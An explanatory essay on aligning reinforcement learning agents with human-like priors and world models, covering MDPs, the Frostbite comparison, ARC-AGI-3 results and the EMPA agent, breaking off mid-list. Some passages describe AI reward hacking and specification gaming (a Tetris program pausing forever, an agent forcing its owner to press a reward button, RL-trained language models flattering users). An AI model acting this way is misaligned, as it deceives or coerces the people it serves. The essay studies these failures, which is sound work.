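# Using human cognitive priors and internal models to align reinforcement learning agents

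## What the proposal is and the ideas it rests on

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called a reinforcement learning (RL) agent, learns by trial to choose actions that bring high reward. A rule called the reward function scores what happens during training. RL agents have beaten people at Atari games, Go and poker, often by learning from the score alone. Some researchers propose to make such agents safer by giving them knowledge, concepts and ways of modelling the world that resemble a person's. They hope that an agent that uses concepts like people's and knows how people think will pursue what people meant when they set it a task.

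The wider problem is AI alignment. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, describes it as the challenge of making autonomous agents act in keeping with people and their values, and finds that the field uses its terms inconsistently. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, defines alignment more narrowly. In *The technical alignment problem* (2026), he counts an agent as aligned if it has the motivations its designers intended, whatever those were. This definition is easier to work with because one can ask whether a household robot is trying to do what its owner meant by "clear the table" without first settling ethical questions.

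### State, action and reward

At any moment the robot's world is in some state: three plates on the table, a half-full glass, the robot by the sink. The robot takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the reward function returns a number. Then the cycle repeats. The standard way to write this down is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has six parts in the notation of Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*:

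M = ⟨S, A, P₀, T, R, γ⟩

- S is the set of states the world can be in.
- A is the set of actions open to the agent, such as gripping a plate or rolling to the sink.
- P₀ gives the probability of each starting state.
- T is the transition function. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.
- R is the reward function. R(s, a) is the score for taking action a in state s.
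- γ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now.

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If the owner said five minutes ago that the cake should stay, the description of the present state has to include that fact, or the robot will act as if the owner had said nothing.

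A policy, π, is the agent's rule for choosing, and π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. The value function V gives, for each state, the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts there and keeps to its policy:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ]

In this equation, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state, averaged over the actions the policy might take. Replacing the average with the value for the best action gives the equation for the optimal value function, from which an agent can determine the best action in every state.

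An agent has to learn V. Many algorithms do this with a reward prediction error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), which compares the reward received, plus the discounted value of the new state, with what the agent had expected. Suppose the robot lifts a tall stack of plates, expects it to go well, and drops them all. The error is negative, so the robot lowers its estimate of the value of "holding a tall stack".

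Reward and value are easy to confuse, and a good deal can go wrong when they differ. The designer writes the reward function, and the agent learns a value function that estimates how much reward a situation or plan will bring. The agent uses the value function to make decisions.

### Learning with a model and without one

An agent can learn all this in two ways. A model-free agent learns directly which actions bring reward, without an explicit model of how its surroundings work. A model-based agent learns to predict its surroundings and uses those predictions to plan its actions. Its world model is the part that estimates what will happen next, given a state and an action. In the notation above, it is the agent's approximation of T. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) distinguishes explicit world models, which an agent can run forward step by step to simulate a future,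 from implicit ones, where the predictive knowledge is somewhere inside a large network and cannot be run separately.

The best-known argument for the model-based kind is a comparison in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016). It uses Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player hops across moving ice floes to build an igloo. The Deep Q-Network, a model-free agent from 2015, practised for the equivalent of 924 hours and scored less than a tenth of what a professional gamer scored after about two hours. Its immediate successors reached 83% and 96% of the gamer's score, but they also practised far more than any person needs to. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play and matched the professional within about twenty minutes.

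Those figures describe agents of a decade ago. The part of the comparison that bears on alignment is about goals. Lake and colleagues listed other goals a Frostbite player could be given, such as getting the lowest possible score, barely beating a friend, touching every floe exactly once, or teaching someone else to play. A person can switch to any of these immediately. The Deep Q-Network would have needed retraining, because the same connections held both its knowledge of the game and its pursuit of the score. They conjectured that people can switch because they keep a model of the game to which they can attach any reward function. Oh gives the same reason for building world models today, which is that designers can change the goal without making the agent relearn how the world works. This is useful to designers who expect to get the goal wrong on the first attempt.

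People come to Frostbite with years of experience, while the network comes with none. Lake and colleagues accepted this objection to the comparison and said it was their point. The game illustrates the role of priors, the assumptions that a learner holds before it sees the data and that determine how it generalises. Suppose the robot watches ten dinners end, and each time the owner carries off plates, bowls and cups. "Remove what people have eaten from" and "remove what is round" both fit all ten evenings, so whichever rule the robot favoured beforehand will determine what it does with a square plate or a round clock. Every learner has priors. Even the Deep Q-Network, which had very little built in, was designed with assumptions about the structure of images. A cognitive prior is a prior of the kind people have, such as the expectation, present in two-month-old infants, that objects persist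 and don't pass through each other.

### How the reward and the wish come apart

Suppose the robot's builders write a reward function that gives one point for every object that leaves the tabletop. The robot could score well by tipping the table over, or by repeatedly lifting a spoon off and putting it back. The builders wanted a tidy kitchen, but the function rewards only the number of removals. This pattern, in which optimising a measure improves the measure at the expense of whatever it leaves out, is usually called Goodhart's law. Byrnes cites a program trained on Tetris that learned to survive forever by pausing the game, and an image classifier, found through a search, that worked out the labels from where the files were stored on the hard drive.

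The robot could still fail with a reward function that gives the right score at every table in training. If those tables only ever held dirty dishes, its value function may learn to favor a bare tabletop, because a bare tabletop always coincided with a job well done. In a new home, the robot might then throw away a half-finished jigsaw and a passport. Byrnes calls this goal misgeneralization, a failure of inner alignment, which holds when the learned value function agrees with the reward that a plan would actually bring. He distinguishes it from specification gaming, a failure of outer alignment, which holds when the reward function agrees with what the designers want.

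Byrnes expects that capable agents will understand what their owners meant, but he denies that this helps by itself. He borrows a thought experiment from the writer Scott Alexander, in which aliens arrive and prove that they created humanity. They intended people to eat their children, but a design mistake meant that people don't. We would understand this intention perfectly and refuse to adopt it. Nor can a designer simply install the motive "do what we mean", because somebody must express it in code, and the code can fail to capture it. For example, if the reward comes from a button that the owner presses when satisfied, an agent might learn to force the owner to press it.

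This worry looks dated to some people because chatbots built on large language models mostly follow instructions in a common-sense way. Byrnes thinks they do so because they learned chiefly by imitating human text, and argues that this behavior won't carry over to agents whose abilities come from reinforcement learning. Developers now train language models with reinforcement learning too, so the distinction is less clear. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (Rao, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) reports that such training often leads the models to flatter and to exploit the reward, which is some evidence that the problem returns with reinforcement learning.

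### Two meanings of "human-like internal model"

The proposal is to give an agent a human-like internal model, which could mean either of two designs. The agent's world model might be organised like a person's, with solid objects, containers, tools and other agents as its basic units. Or it might include a model of the agent's owner, covering what the owner believes, notices, wants and is likely to do.

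Either can exist without the other. A robot could sort the kitchen into plates, cups and food exactly as its owner does, yet fail to detect that she is still eating. She could give it instructions in ordinary words, but it would take her plate before she finished. Another robot could predict to the second when she will reach for her glass, using features that no one can name. It would wait for her to finish, but a builder who wanted to reward it for waiting would struggle to find where its model represents "still eating".

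They are also connected, because a person's world model includes other people. Lake and colleagues list intuitive psychology, along with intuitive physics, among the abilities that infants show early. Infants expect agents to have goals and to pursue them efficiently. With the same ability, a novice who watches an expert avoid the birds in Frostbite can conclude that birds are dangerous without ever touching one. So an agent that copied human cognition thoroughly would also get a model of the person, though most actual systems copy much less.

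"Human-like" can mean different things. Momennejad (2022), in *A Rubric for Human-like Agents and NeuroAI*, distinguishes agents that behave like people, agents whose workings resemble a brain's, and agents that solve an engineering problem, and warns that success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. Her clearest example comes from vision. Researchers could use the inner layers of certain image-recognition networks to predict the firing of neurons in the visual cortex, but those networks misclassified pictures after changes too small for a person to see. Networks made robust to such changes then failed to make the mistakes that people make. Resembling the brain did not make these networks behave like people, and there's no reason to assume that it would give an agent human values.

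### What human-likeness is supposed to do

Proponents of the approach make three claims, though few make all three. The first is that if an agent shares human concepts, people can express their goals to it and it will generalise them as intended. The second is that an agent that knows how people think can infer what they want. The third is that human-like drives give an agent reasons to care about what people want.

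The instruction "Clear the table" depends on many concepts, including dish, leftovers, rubbish, belongings and being finished with something. If a robot's world model has a variable for "the owner has finished with this", its builders can attach a goal to that variable, and the robot will then treat a square plate, a paper cup and a banana skin much as the owner would. If the model has only "object on surface", the builders have no suitable variable to attach the goal to. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue on these grounds in *Concept Alignment* that people and machines have to share concepts before they can share values. One of their examples is an image classifier that learned to apply the word "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. Another is the young child who thinks a tall thin glass holds more than a short wide one, even after watching someone pour the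 same amount of juice into both. An adult and that child will have trouble agreeing on a fair share of juice, even though neither is being greedy.

More examples alone won't align a machine's concepts with a person's. *Concept Alignment* illustrates this with a puzzle from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean rabbit, undetached rabbit part, or a stage in a rabbit's life, and everything the linguist observes fits all three. Human learners settle on "rabbit" because they share assumptions about which things are worth naming, which is the argument for giving machines similar priors. Shared concepts can't be enough, though, because, as Rane and colleagues point out, people already share most of their concepts and still disagree about values, sometimes violently.

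When nobody has specified a robot's goal, the robot has to infer it from what people do. The usual method is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward function that would explain someone's behaviour. It goes wrong when it assumes that people know everything the observer knows. In their 2023 paper, Rane and colleagues imagine someone standing in a bicycle lane. An observer who assumes that the person knows about the lane might conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle. Similarly, if a household robot's owner washes a plate by hand because she hasn't noticed that the dishwasher is empty, a robot that ignores what she failed to notice will infer that she enjoys washing up and leave her the rest of the dishes. A robot with a model of her attention would load the dishwasher instead, but it could also use that model to tell when she isn't looking.

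The claim about drives concerns why the robot would act on what it knows about her. Byrnes argues in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that the human brain has its own reward function, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, which makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. On his account, even compassion and the love of justice grow, directly or indirectly, out of that function. Intelligence alone would not produce them. The game-playing program MuZero, for example, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero. A programmer who builds a brain-like agent will therefore have to choose a reward function for it. The table-clearing robot's built-in reward might depend on how the people in the room are faring, so that it stops when a hot dish is about to land on someone's hand, even if nobody thought to forbid that. Writing code that does this reliably is, in Byrnes's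 words, "an open problem".

The claims depend on one another. A drive that responds to other people's distress needs a concept of distress in the world model, and if that concept is inaccurate, the drive will respond to the wrong things. A robot with concepts and a good model of its owner but no such drive would be like the humans facing the aliens, who understand but are unmoved.

An obvious objection is that humans are not safe. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) raise it against their own proposal in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, noting that people wage war, favour their own kin and group, and fall for manipulation. Their answer is to copy selectively, for instance taking robust perception and the capacity for cooperation while leaving out the known faults. This is sensible, but it assumes that the good traits can be separated from the bad ones. Nobody has shown that this is possible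 for social motives in particular, for example that an agent could have loyalty to friends without hostility to outsiders.

### Where the ideas come from

Reinforcement learning took its first ideas from the psychology of trial-and-error learning in animals, and later informed research on the brain. *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths, 2020) traces the prediction error to a 1959 checkers program. In the 1990s, neuroscientists found that dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire in a pattern that closely matches this error. Lake and colleagues review good evidence that the brain also plans with a model, as well as relying on habit.

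The modern proposals draw mainly on two sources. The first is the programme of Lake and colleagues, which treats learning as building causal models and would start machines off with something like an infant's grasp of objects and agents. They argued that this would make learning faster and more flexible; other people later made the argument from safety. The second is brain-inspired model-based RL, where Byrnes's work is the most developed on the safety side. The two differ on what is there at the start. Byrnes holds that the cortex learns its world model from scratch and that evolution supplied mainly the steering, and he places Joshua Tenenbaum, one of Lake's co-authors, in the opposing school. The 2016 paper is officially neutral on whether its ingredients are innate or learned early. The dispute matters to builders because it affects whether they should spend their effort on built-in concepts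 or on the reward function.

No finished system combines all of these parts. Rao and colleagues come close with a design that is still only a proposal. It keeps the world model separate from the networks that choose actions, which they argue would be safer and easier to interpret. Mineault and colleagues describe many of the ideas they collect as "in embryonic form", scattered through white papers and blog posts. Oh lists long-range planning and goal formation among the unsolved problems of world models. The evidence comes from separate experiments on priors, world models, concepts, inference, drives and moral rules, mostly by groups who were not trying to build the whole agent.

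## Deciding which human knowledge the agent should start with

A builder who wants an agent to generalise as people do has to choose which human assumptions to give it, and whether to write them in by hand or let training supply them. The obvious candidates come from developmental psychology. Psychologists use the term core knowledge for the early-developing human grasp of objects, agents, number and space. Builders also consider two assumptions about explanation in general, concerning causes and simplicity. For the table-clearing robot, the six amount to this:

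- Objects hold together, move as wholes and go on existing out of sight. The fork is still under the napkin.
- Agents move by themselves and pursue goals. A hand approaching a glass is probably going to pick it up, while an orange rolling towards it is not going to do anything on purpose.
- Space has distances, insides and outsides, and turning a thing doesn't change its shape. An upside-down bowl is the same bowl, but the soup is no longer in it.
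- Collections have sizes, which a learner can compare without knowing any numerals. Four guests and three forks leave someone without a fork.
- Events have causes, and only a change to the cause will change the effect. If the table wobbles because one leg is short, moving the plates won't help.
- Of two explanations that fit equally well, the simpler is more likely to be true.

Bayes' rule shows how much such assumptions can matter. Take the two rules that fitted all ten of the robot's evenings, and call "remove what people have eaten from" E and "remove what is round" R. After the robot has seen the data d, its relative confidence in them is

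P(E | d) / P(R | d) = [P(d | E) / P(d | R)] × [P(E) / P(R)]

Both rules predicted every evening perfectly, so the first ratio on the right is 1 and the data don't change the odds. A robot that started with odds of four to one on "round" keeps those odds, so it puts the clock in the sink.

A preference for simplicity can set those starting odds, but the result still depends on which basic concepts the designer gives the robot. A common version makes a rule's prior probability proportional to 2^(−L), where L is the rule's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the probability. That length depends on the concepts available for writing the rule. A robot whose basic concepts are shapes can express "round" briefly, but it needs a long rule for "eaten from" unless it also has concepts of people and meals.

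### What people bring to a new game

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on particular assumptions by building a game and then redrawing it so that those assumptions no longer applied. In the original game, a small figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and carries it to a door. The redrawn versions kept the same underlying structure, reward and shortest route. A different group of 120 people, recruited online, played each version. They were told to finish quickly using the arrow keys, but not what finishing involved.

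| What the researchers changed | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original game) | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders needed an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks replaced the meaningful pictures | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures filled the empty space, so players couldn't see where to walk or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures had misleading meanings, such as coins for monsters | 6.1 | 13.7 |
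| As with the textures, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| As with the plain blocks, and decoy blocks hid which ones mattered | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

Turning gravity sideways or reversing the arrow keys increased the time much less, to about three minutes. In the hardest version, so many people gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay, and many of those who finished said they managed it only by memorising the game.

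Dubey and colleagues concluded that general assumptions matter more than specific ones. Knowing that distinct things are worth investigating mattered most, followed by expecting things that look alike to behave alike, and then by knowing what keys and ladders are for. They noticed that infants acquire these in about the same order. Infants have the expectations about objects at two months, begin grouping by similarity at three to five months, and take until about 18 months to tell a safe step from a cliff. The ranking is less secure than it looks in the table, because the two single changes that slowed players most were each made on top of another change. Hiding the objects added 3.4 minutes to the 2.5 already added by hiding their meanings, and removing visual similarity added 2.9 minutes to the 2.9 already added by the textures.

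To check whether the new pictures were simply harder to look at, the researchers trained an RL agent on a smaller game with similar changes, since the full game was too hard for the agents of the time. Hiding meanings, objects or walkable surfaces made no significant difference to the agent, because it had never had that knowledge. But it needed nearly twice as many moves when similar things no longer looked similar. The researchers attributed this to its convolutional network, which applies the same visual filters everywhere in an image.

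The most useful observation for alignment is that nearly everyone who played the original game fetched the key before going to the door, although nobody had told them to. In the version with plain blocks, only 42 of 120 did. People were using their priors to work out what they were supposed to do as well as how the game worked. A builder who hopes an agent will understand incomplete instructions is hoping it will have the same ability.

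A prior about which objects exist doesn't specify how they interact. *Inductive biases in theory-based reinforcement learning* (Pouncy and Gershman, 2022) studies this question using theory-based RL, in which the agent's world model is an explicit set of rules about kinds of objects and their interactions. Restricting the agent to theories of that form, which the paper calls a syntactic constraint, makes learning much faster. Pouncy and Gershman found that people also have semantic biases, which are about a theory's content. In a kitchen, "the knife cuts the bread" and "the bread cuts the knife" have the same form, so a learner with only the syntactic constraint would have to test both. When Pouncy and Gershman built a catalogue of semantic biases into a theory-based agent, it learned video games in a more human-like way, so object-and-rule models alone don't account for how people learn.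 However, the result shows only that the agent became more like people, which can include making their mistakes.

### The dispute over building knowledge in

The best-known argument against giving agents human knowledge is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton reviewed seventy years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Researchers built in what they knew about the problem, which helped for a while and satisfied them. Then progress levelled off, and search and learning, general methods that could use more computing power, overtook the researchers' approach. Sutton wanted designers to build in only the means of discovering things, not what people had already discovered.

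Defenders of priors reply that data and computing power are often scarce, and that a robot can't break ten thousand plates to learn about them. They add that the robot could not have learned which rule to follow from more evenings like the ten it had. Sutton's position is compatible with part of this reply. He acknowledged that successful vision networks keep a few built-in assumptions, including convolution, which the RL agent in the experiment by Dubey and colleagues also relied on. The two sides still disagree about how much a designer should write in by hand and how much a large training run will supply.

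Results on the ARC puzzles, a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019, show how this dispute has developed. A solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, reports that the winner of the first competition in 2020 scored about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and that this approach dominated for three years. In 2024, systems that kept training during the test reached 53.5%. The leading models now score 98.5% on that first set of puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

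Hand-built knowledge can still be useful when money is short. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) describes a solver with no neural network. It searches for the program that best compresses the examples, guided by hand-written detectors for core knowledge. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks in the harder second series, ARC-AGI-2, for $0.000035 a task. The best models score above 95% on that series. Case and Danger don't want the field to return to purely symbolic systems, and their own solver did better when they combined it with a neural one.

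### A test that needs only core knowledge

Scores on the older puzzles are less reliable evidence because developers can generate millions of similar puzzles to train on. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this has happened, deliberately or not. It noticed a Google model using ARC's numbering of colours, though the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. The foundation's third series, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games instead of puzzles, and the 110 private games are deliberately different from the 25 public ones.

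The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can use a few keys and sometimes click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The designers allowed coherent objects, basic geometry, simple physics such as gravity and bouncing, and things that act with intent. They banned letters, numerals, pictures of real things such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". The result is close to the version in which Dubey and colleagues replaced the pictures with plain blocks, so that people could still make out objects but not what they represented.

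Scoring rewards a player for needing little experience. If the typical person finishes a level in h actions and the agent takes a, the agent's score for the level is

S = (h / a)²

with a cap slightly above the human standard. An agent that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones. Thinking is free, since only actions that affect the game count.

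ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports a study of 458 members of the public in which each game was beaten by at least two people. In this sense, people can solve 100% of the games. But of the 342 attempts at the 25 public games, only 145 (42%) ended with the whole game solved. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only two of the twelve who tried another did. Because h is the median among people who completed the level, agents are compared only with people who succeeded.

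At the launch in March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, the highest of any reasoning model (a large language model trained to write out a chain of reasoning before it answers or acts). Models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.10% and 0.40%. For a few months, these results seemed to strongly support building core knowledge into agents.

Part of the trouble was memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, but the official setup discarded the model's reasoning after each action, according to the technology news site The Decoder. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of keeping that reasoning and summarising old material when it grew too long. With these changes, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. ARC Prize replied that its standard setup leaves out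 such provider-specific features so that it can compare models fairly. It now publishes scores with and without them.

In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where it keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% in the provider's setup, which uses OpenAI's own way of preserving its reasoning. In the provider's setup, it scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting. In a run at the highest setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the foundation's 4 December results, in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in the provider's setup and 70.3% in the standard one, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%.

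Smaller systems have followed. The winner of the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition, which required entrants to run offline, scored 72.56%. Frieder (2026) scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with an open model made to fit on a single graphics card (*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*). The agent tries short bursts of actions and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the hypotheses it has ruled out. Earlier, in July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reached about 99% on the easier public games by making existing models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened in the game, and plan with it (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*).

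These designers mostly supplied a method of investigation, the kind of built-in help Sutton recommended, although Zeng and colleagues also tell the model to look for objects, variables and relations. More specific help transferred poorly to other games. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to write supporting software for three of the games. One such package raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but left it at 0% on a further game.

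### What the scores settle

Lake and colleagues' comparison on Frostbite suggested that an agent without something like an infant's starting knowledge would need far more practice than a person. An agent can now learn new games that require only core knowledge without needing far more practice than a person, even if nobody has built in modules for objects or other agents. A builder who wants to write core knowledge by hand therefore needs a reason other than faster learning in the new environment.

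The scores don't show that priors are unnecessary, because Astra had evidently learned the relevant assumptions. It came to the games after an enormous amount of training, which the scoring doesn't count, and its notes are full of objects, positions, lengths and orientations. The 99.9% run also cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, compared with about $13 per game attempted for a human tester. The old efficiency argument may still hold for a while for a cheap household robot with a small computer.

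The alignment argument is about whether an agent will extend an instruction to new cases as the person who gave it would. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure this. Every game has a fixed win condition that the software checks, so two agents could divide the grid into different units and get the same score. The designers also excluded everything cultural, including concepts such as "leftovers", "rubbish" and "belongings". An agent could therefore play all 135 games perfectly and still throw away something a person wanted to keep, such as a passport.

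Astra's notes contain some encouraging evidence. One line records the turn, the player's position, and the fact that the player is carrying nothing and facing west, which is how a person might describe the scene. But in the setup where it does best, Astra carries much of its reasoning from one step to the next in a form ARC Prize can't see. A direct test would be to give the same ambiguous goal to two agents that play equally well, one with human-like priors and one without, and see which pursues it as intended. Neither ARC Prize nor Dubey and colleagues ran such a test.

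### Priors to leave out

More human knowledge does not always improve performance, even in games. Dubey and colleagues made a simple game with a robot, a princess and some rewards hidden in empty space. All the human players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. The researchers consider this a drawback of strong priors, and for exploration it is. A safety researcher might be less concerned, since the players pursued what appeared to be the game's goal.

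Language models can acquire much more specific expectations, which can mislead them in unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026) examined 160 replays of the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Both repeatedly mistook the new games for old ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. A game about combining keys was mistaken for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball at bricks. Once a model had settled on a resemblance, it spent its actions testing things that only made sense in the other game. Success could also entrench a mistake. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. It kept a version of that theory in the second level, where the rules mattered more, and never recovered.

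Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much evidence an agent needs to abandon a wrong assumption. Suppose an agent starts a thousand times more confident in Breakout's rules than in the true ones, and each move has a result that is three times as likely under the true rules. The agent will come to favor the true rules at the seventh move. If it tries only moves for which both sets of rules predict the same result, it won't learn which set is right, and if it gave the true rules a probability of zero, no evidence can change that. So a builder should prefer general assumptions to specific ones, rule nothing out completely, and have the agent choose actions that could prove it wrong.

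Some human habits of inference should be left out entirely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often neglect base rates, meaning how common something is. Suppose one visitor in a thousand is a burglar, and a robot's camera flags every burglar but also 5% of everyone else. Among a thousand visitors, it will flag the burglar and about fifty innocent people, so a flagged visitor has roughly a 2% chance of being a burglar. Many people would guess 95%. A robot that copied their judgement would lock out about fifty innocent people for each burglar, even though it could calculate the correct probability.

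Stereotypes are priors too, about a person on the strength of a group. A robot that expects women to do the washing-up will hand the dishes to the woman at the table, see her wash them, and count this as confirmation. Even a correct average would be a poor guide to her in particular, and she could reasonably object to being treated as one. (Harmful motives, such as hostility to outsiders, are a separate problem that belongs with the choice of drives.)

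The robot should still know that people make these mistakes. Its owner may overestimate the danger from a flagged visitor, and a robot that assumes she reasons perfectly will misread why she bolted the door. The robot should include these errors in its model of her without making them in its own reasoning about visitors.

A builder who writes the priors by hand, as Case and Danger did, can easily leave one out because each is a separate piece of code. A model trained on human text and games learns about gravity and Tetris but also picks up stereotypes, and its builder has to find the unwanted priors by testing.

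## Building a world model that works like a person's

Priors give the robot a starting point, but to clear a table it also needs a world model that predicts what will happen if it pulls the tablecloth or adds a ninth plate to the stack. Researchers have tried three ways to give agents human-like world models. Some design a small language for expressing theories and have the agent search for one that fits what it sees. Others have a language model write the world model as a computer program. Still others use no separate world model and rely on what a language model has absorbed from human writing.

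### A hand-written language of theories

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, introduced EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent), a theory-based RL agent that learns new video games. EMPA doesn't work from pixels. It receives a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, and it describes each game in part of the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), a compact notation for simple Atari-style games. A description has three parts:

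- Objects: whether each kind of object moves by itself, how fast, and whether it chases or avoids anything.
- Interactions: what happens when two kinds of object touch. One might push, destroy, pick up or transform the other, and a rule can have a condition, such as "only if the player holds a key".
- Endings: which kind of object has to run out for the player to win or lose.

This format already includes much of core knowledge, including solid objects, agents with goals, and the assumption that things affect each other only by contact. That still leaves a great deal to learn, since ten kinds of object allow more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible games.

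EMPA narrows these down with Bayes' rule. If θ is a description of the game, s the states observed so far and a the actions taken, then

p(θ | s, a) ∝ p(s | θ, a) × p(θ)

The likelihood splits into factors for objects that move freely, objects that collide, and the end of the game, so EMPA can update each part of its theory separately, without comparing whole games.

Suppose the player touches a blue block for the first time. The block vanishes and the player survives. With some illustrative numbers, the update looks like this:

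| What the block might be | Probability before | Likelihood of what happened | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Collectable | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 0.98 |
| Deadly | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

The products add up to 0.292, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. EMPA itself starts with equal probabilities, which would also give about 0.98 here. Ten dinners weren't enough for the robot, but one touch is enough in this case because the three hypotheses predict different results.

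EMPA assumes that objects of a kind behave alike and that the same contact always has the same effect, so it needs to touch only one blue block to learn what touching any of them does. If something later breaks a rule, EMPA adds the smallest condition that explains the exception. For example, if a door that used to block the player now lets them through, EMPA revises the rule so that the door blocks anyone without a key.

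EMPA also decides which evidence to collect. If it has never seen two kinds of object touch, it sets a goal of bringing them together, even when that takes a long plan. Whenever the player's character gains or loses an item, EMPA repeats its tests with that character, because the results may have changed. To find out how the game ends, it tries to get rid of every object of each kind it knows how to remove.

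EMPA plans by using its most probable theory to simulate possible futures and searching through them. The search gives partial credit for reaching subgoals, such as picking up one of five diamonds, and a little more for getting closer to the next. It drops simulated states that contain nothing new. While carrying out a plan, EMPA checks each prediction against what happens, and replans if its character is in the wrong place or a nearby dangerous object has moved unexpectedly.

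Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, with twenty people playing each game. Every object was a plain coloured block, so players couldn't guess its role from a picture. The measure of learning rewarded both progress and speed:

efficiency = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

EMPA was between a tenth and ten times as efficient as people on 79 of the 90 games, and more efficient than people on about two-thirds. DDQN, an improved version of the Deep Q-Network, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. People and EMPA could finish a game modelled on Zelda within 500 steps. DDQN took 100,000 steps to win four levels and still hadn't won the fifth after a million.

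The comparison mainly shows how much the built-in knowledge helps, because people usually finish these games within 1,000 actions, when a deep RL agent is still moving at random. The researchers didn't intend it as a fair contest. EMPA also needed more than its rule language. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced its planned experiments with random exploration, it failed many games that required a sequence of steps before any reward.

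The most important result for safety is that people and EMPA touched objects that kill the player only a handful of times before learning to avoid them, whereas DDQN typically touched them hundreds or thousands of times. But even a handful is too many in a kitchen, where a robot that learned by making every pair of things touch would eventually touch a carving knife to a cat.

EMPA was also tested under unusually favourable conditions. The test games were themselves VGDL programs, so the true rules were always among its hypotheses, and the researchers told it which block was the player and which were walls. They acknowledged that the approach might not work as well in a world that matched its language less closely. Nobody has a language that matches a kitchen as closely as VGDL matched these games. VGDL can express that one thing destroys another on contact, but not that milk goes off or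 that someone has finished eating.

### World models written as program code

A general programming language can express such rules. TheoryCoder, the agent in *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025), keeps theory-based RL but has a large language model write the theory in Python. It plans on two levels, choosing broad steps first and then simulating the details. A follow-up, *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026), has the agent build its own library of reusable concepts so people don't have to supply them by hand. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for language-model agents, explains that code is appealing because people can inspect, rerun and check the world model separately from the language model that wrote it.

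Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, used the following procedure for board and card games:

1. The agent plays a few games with random moves. The experiments used records of five.
2. A language model reads the rules and these records. It then writes functions for which moves are legal, what each move does, what each player can see, how to score the game and when it ends.
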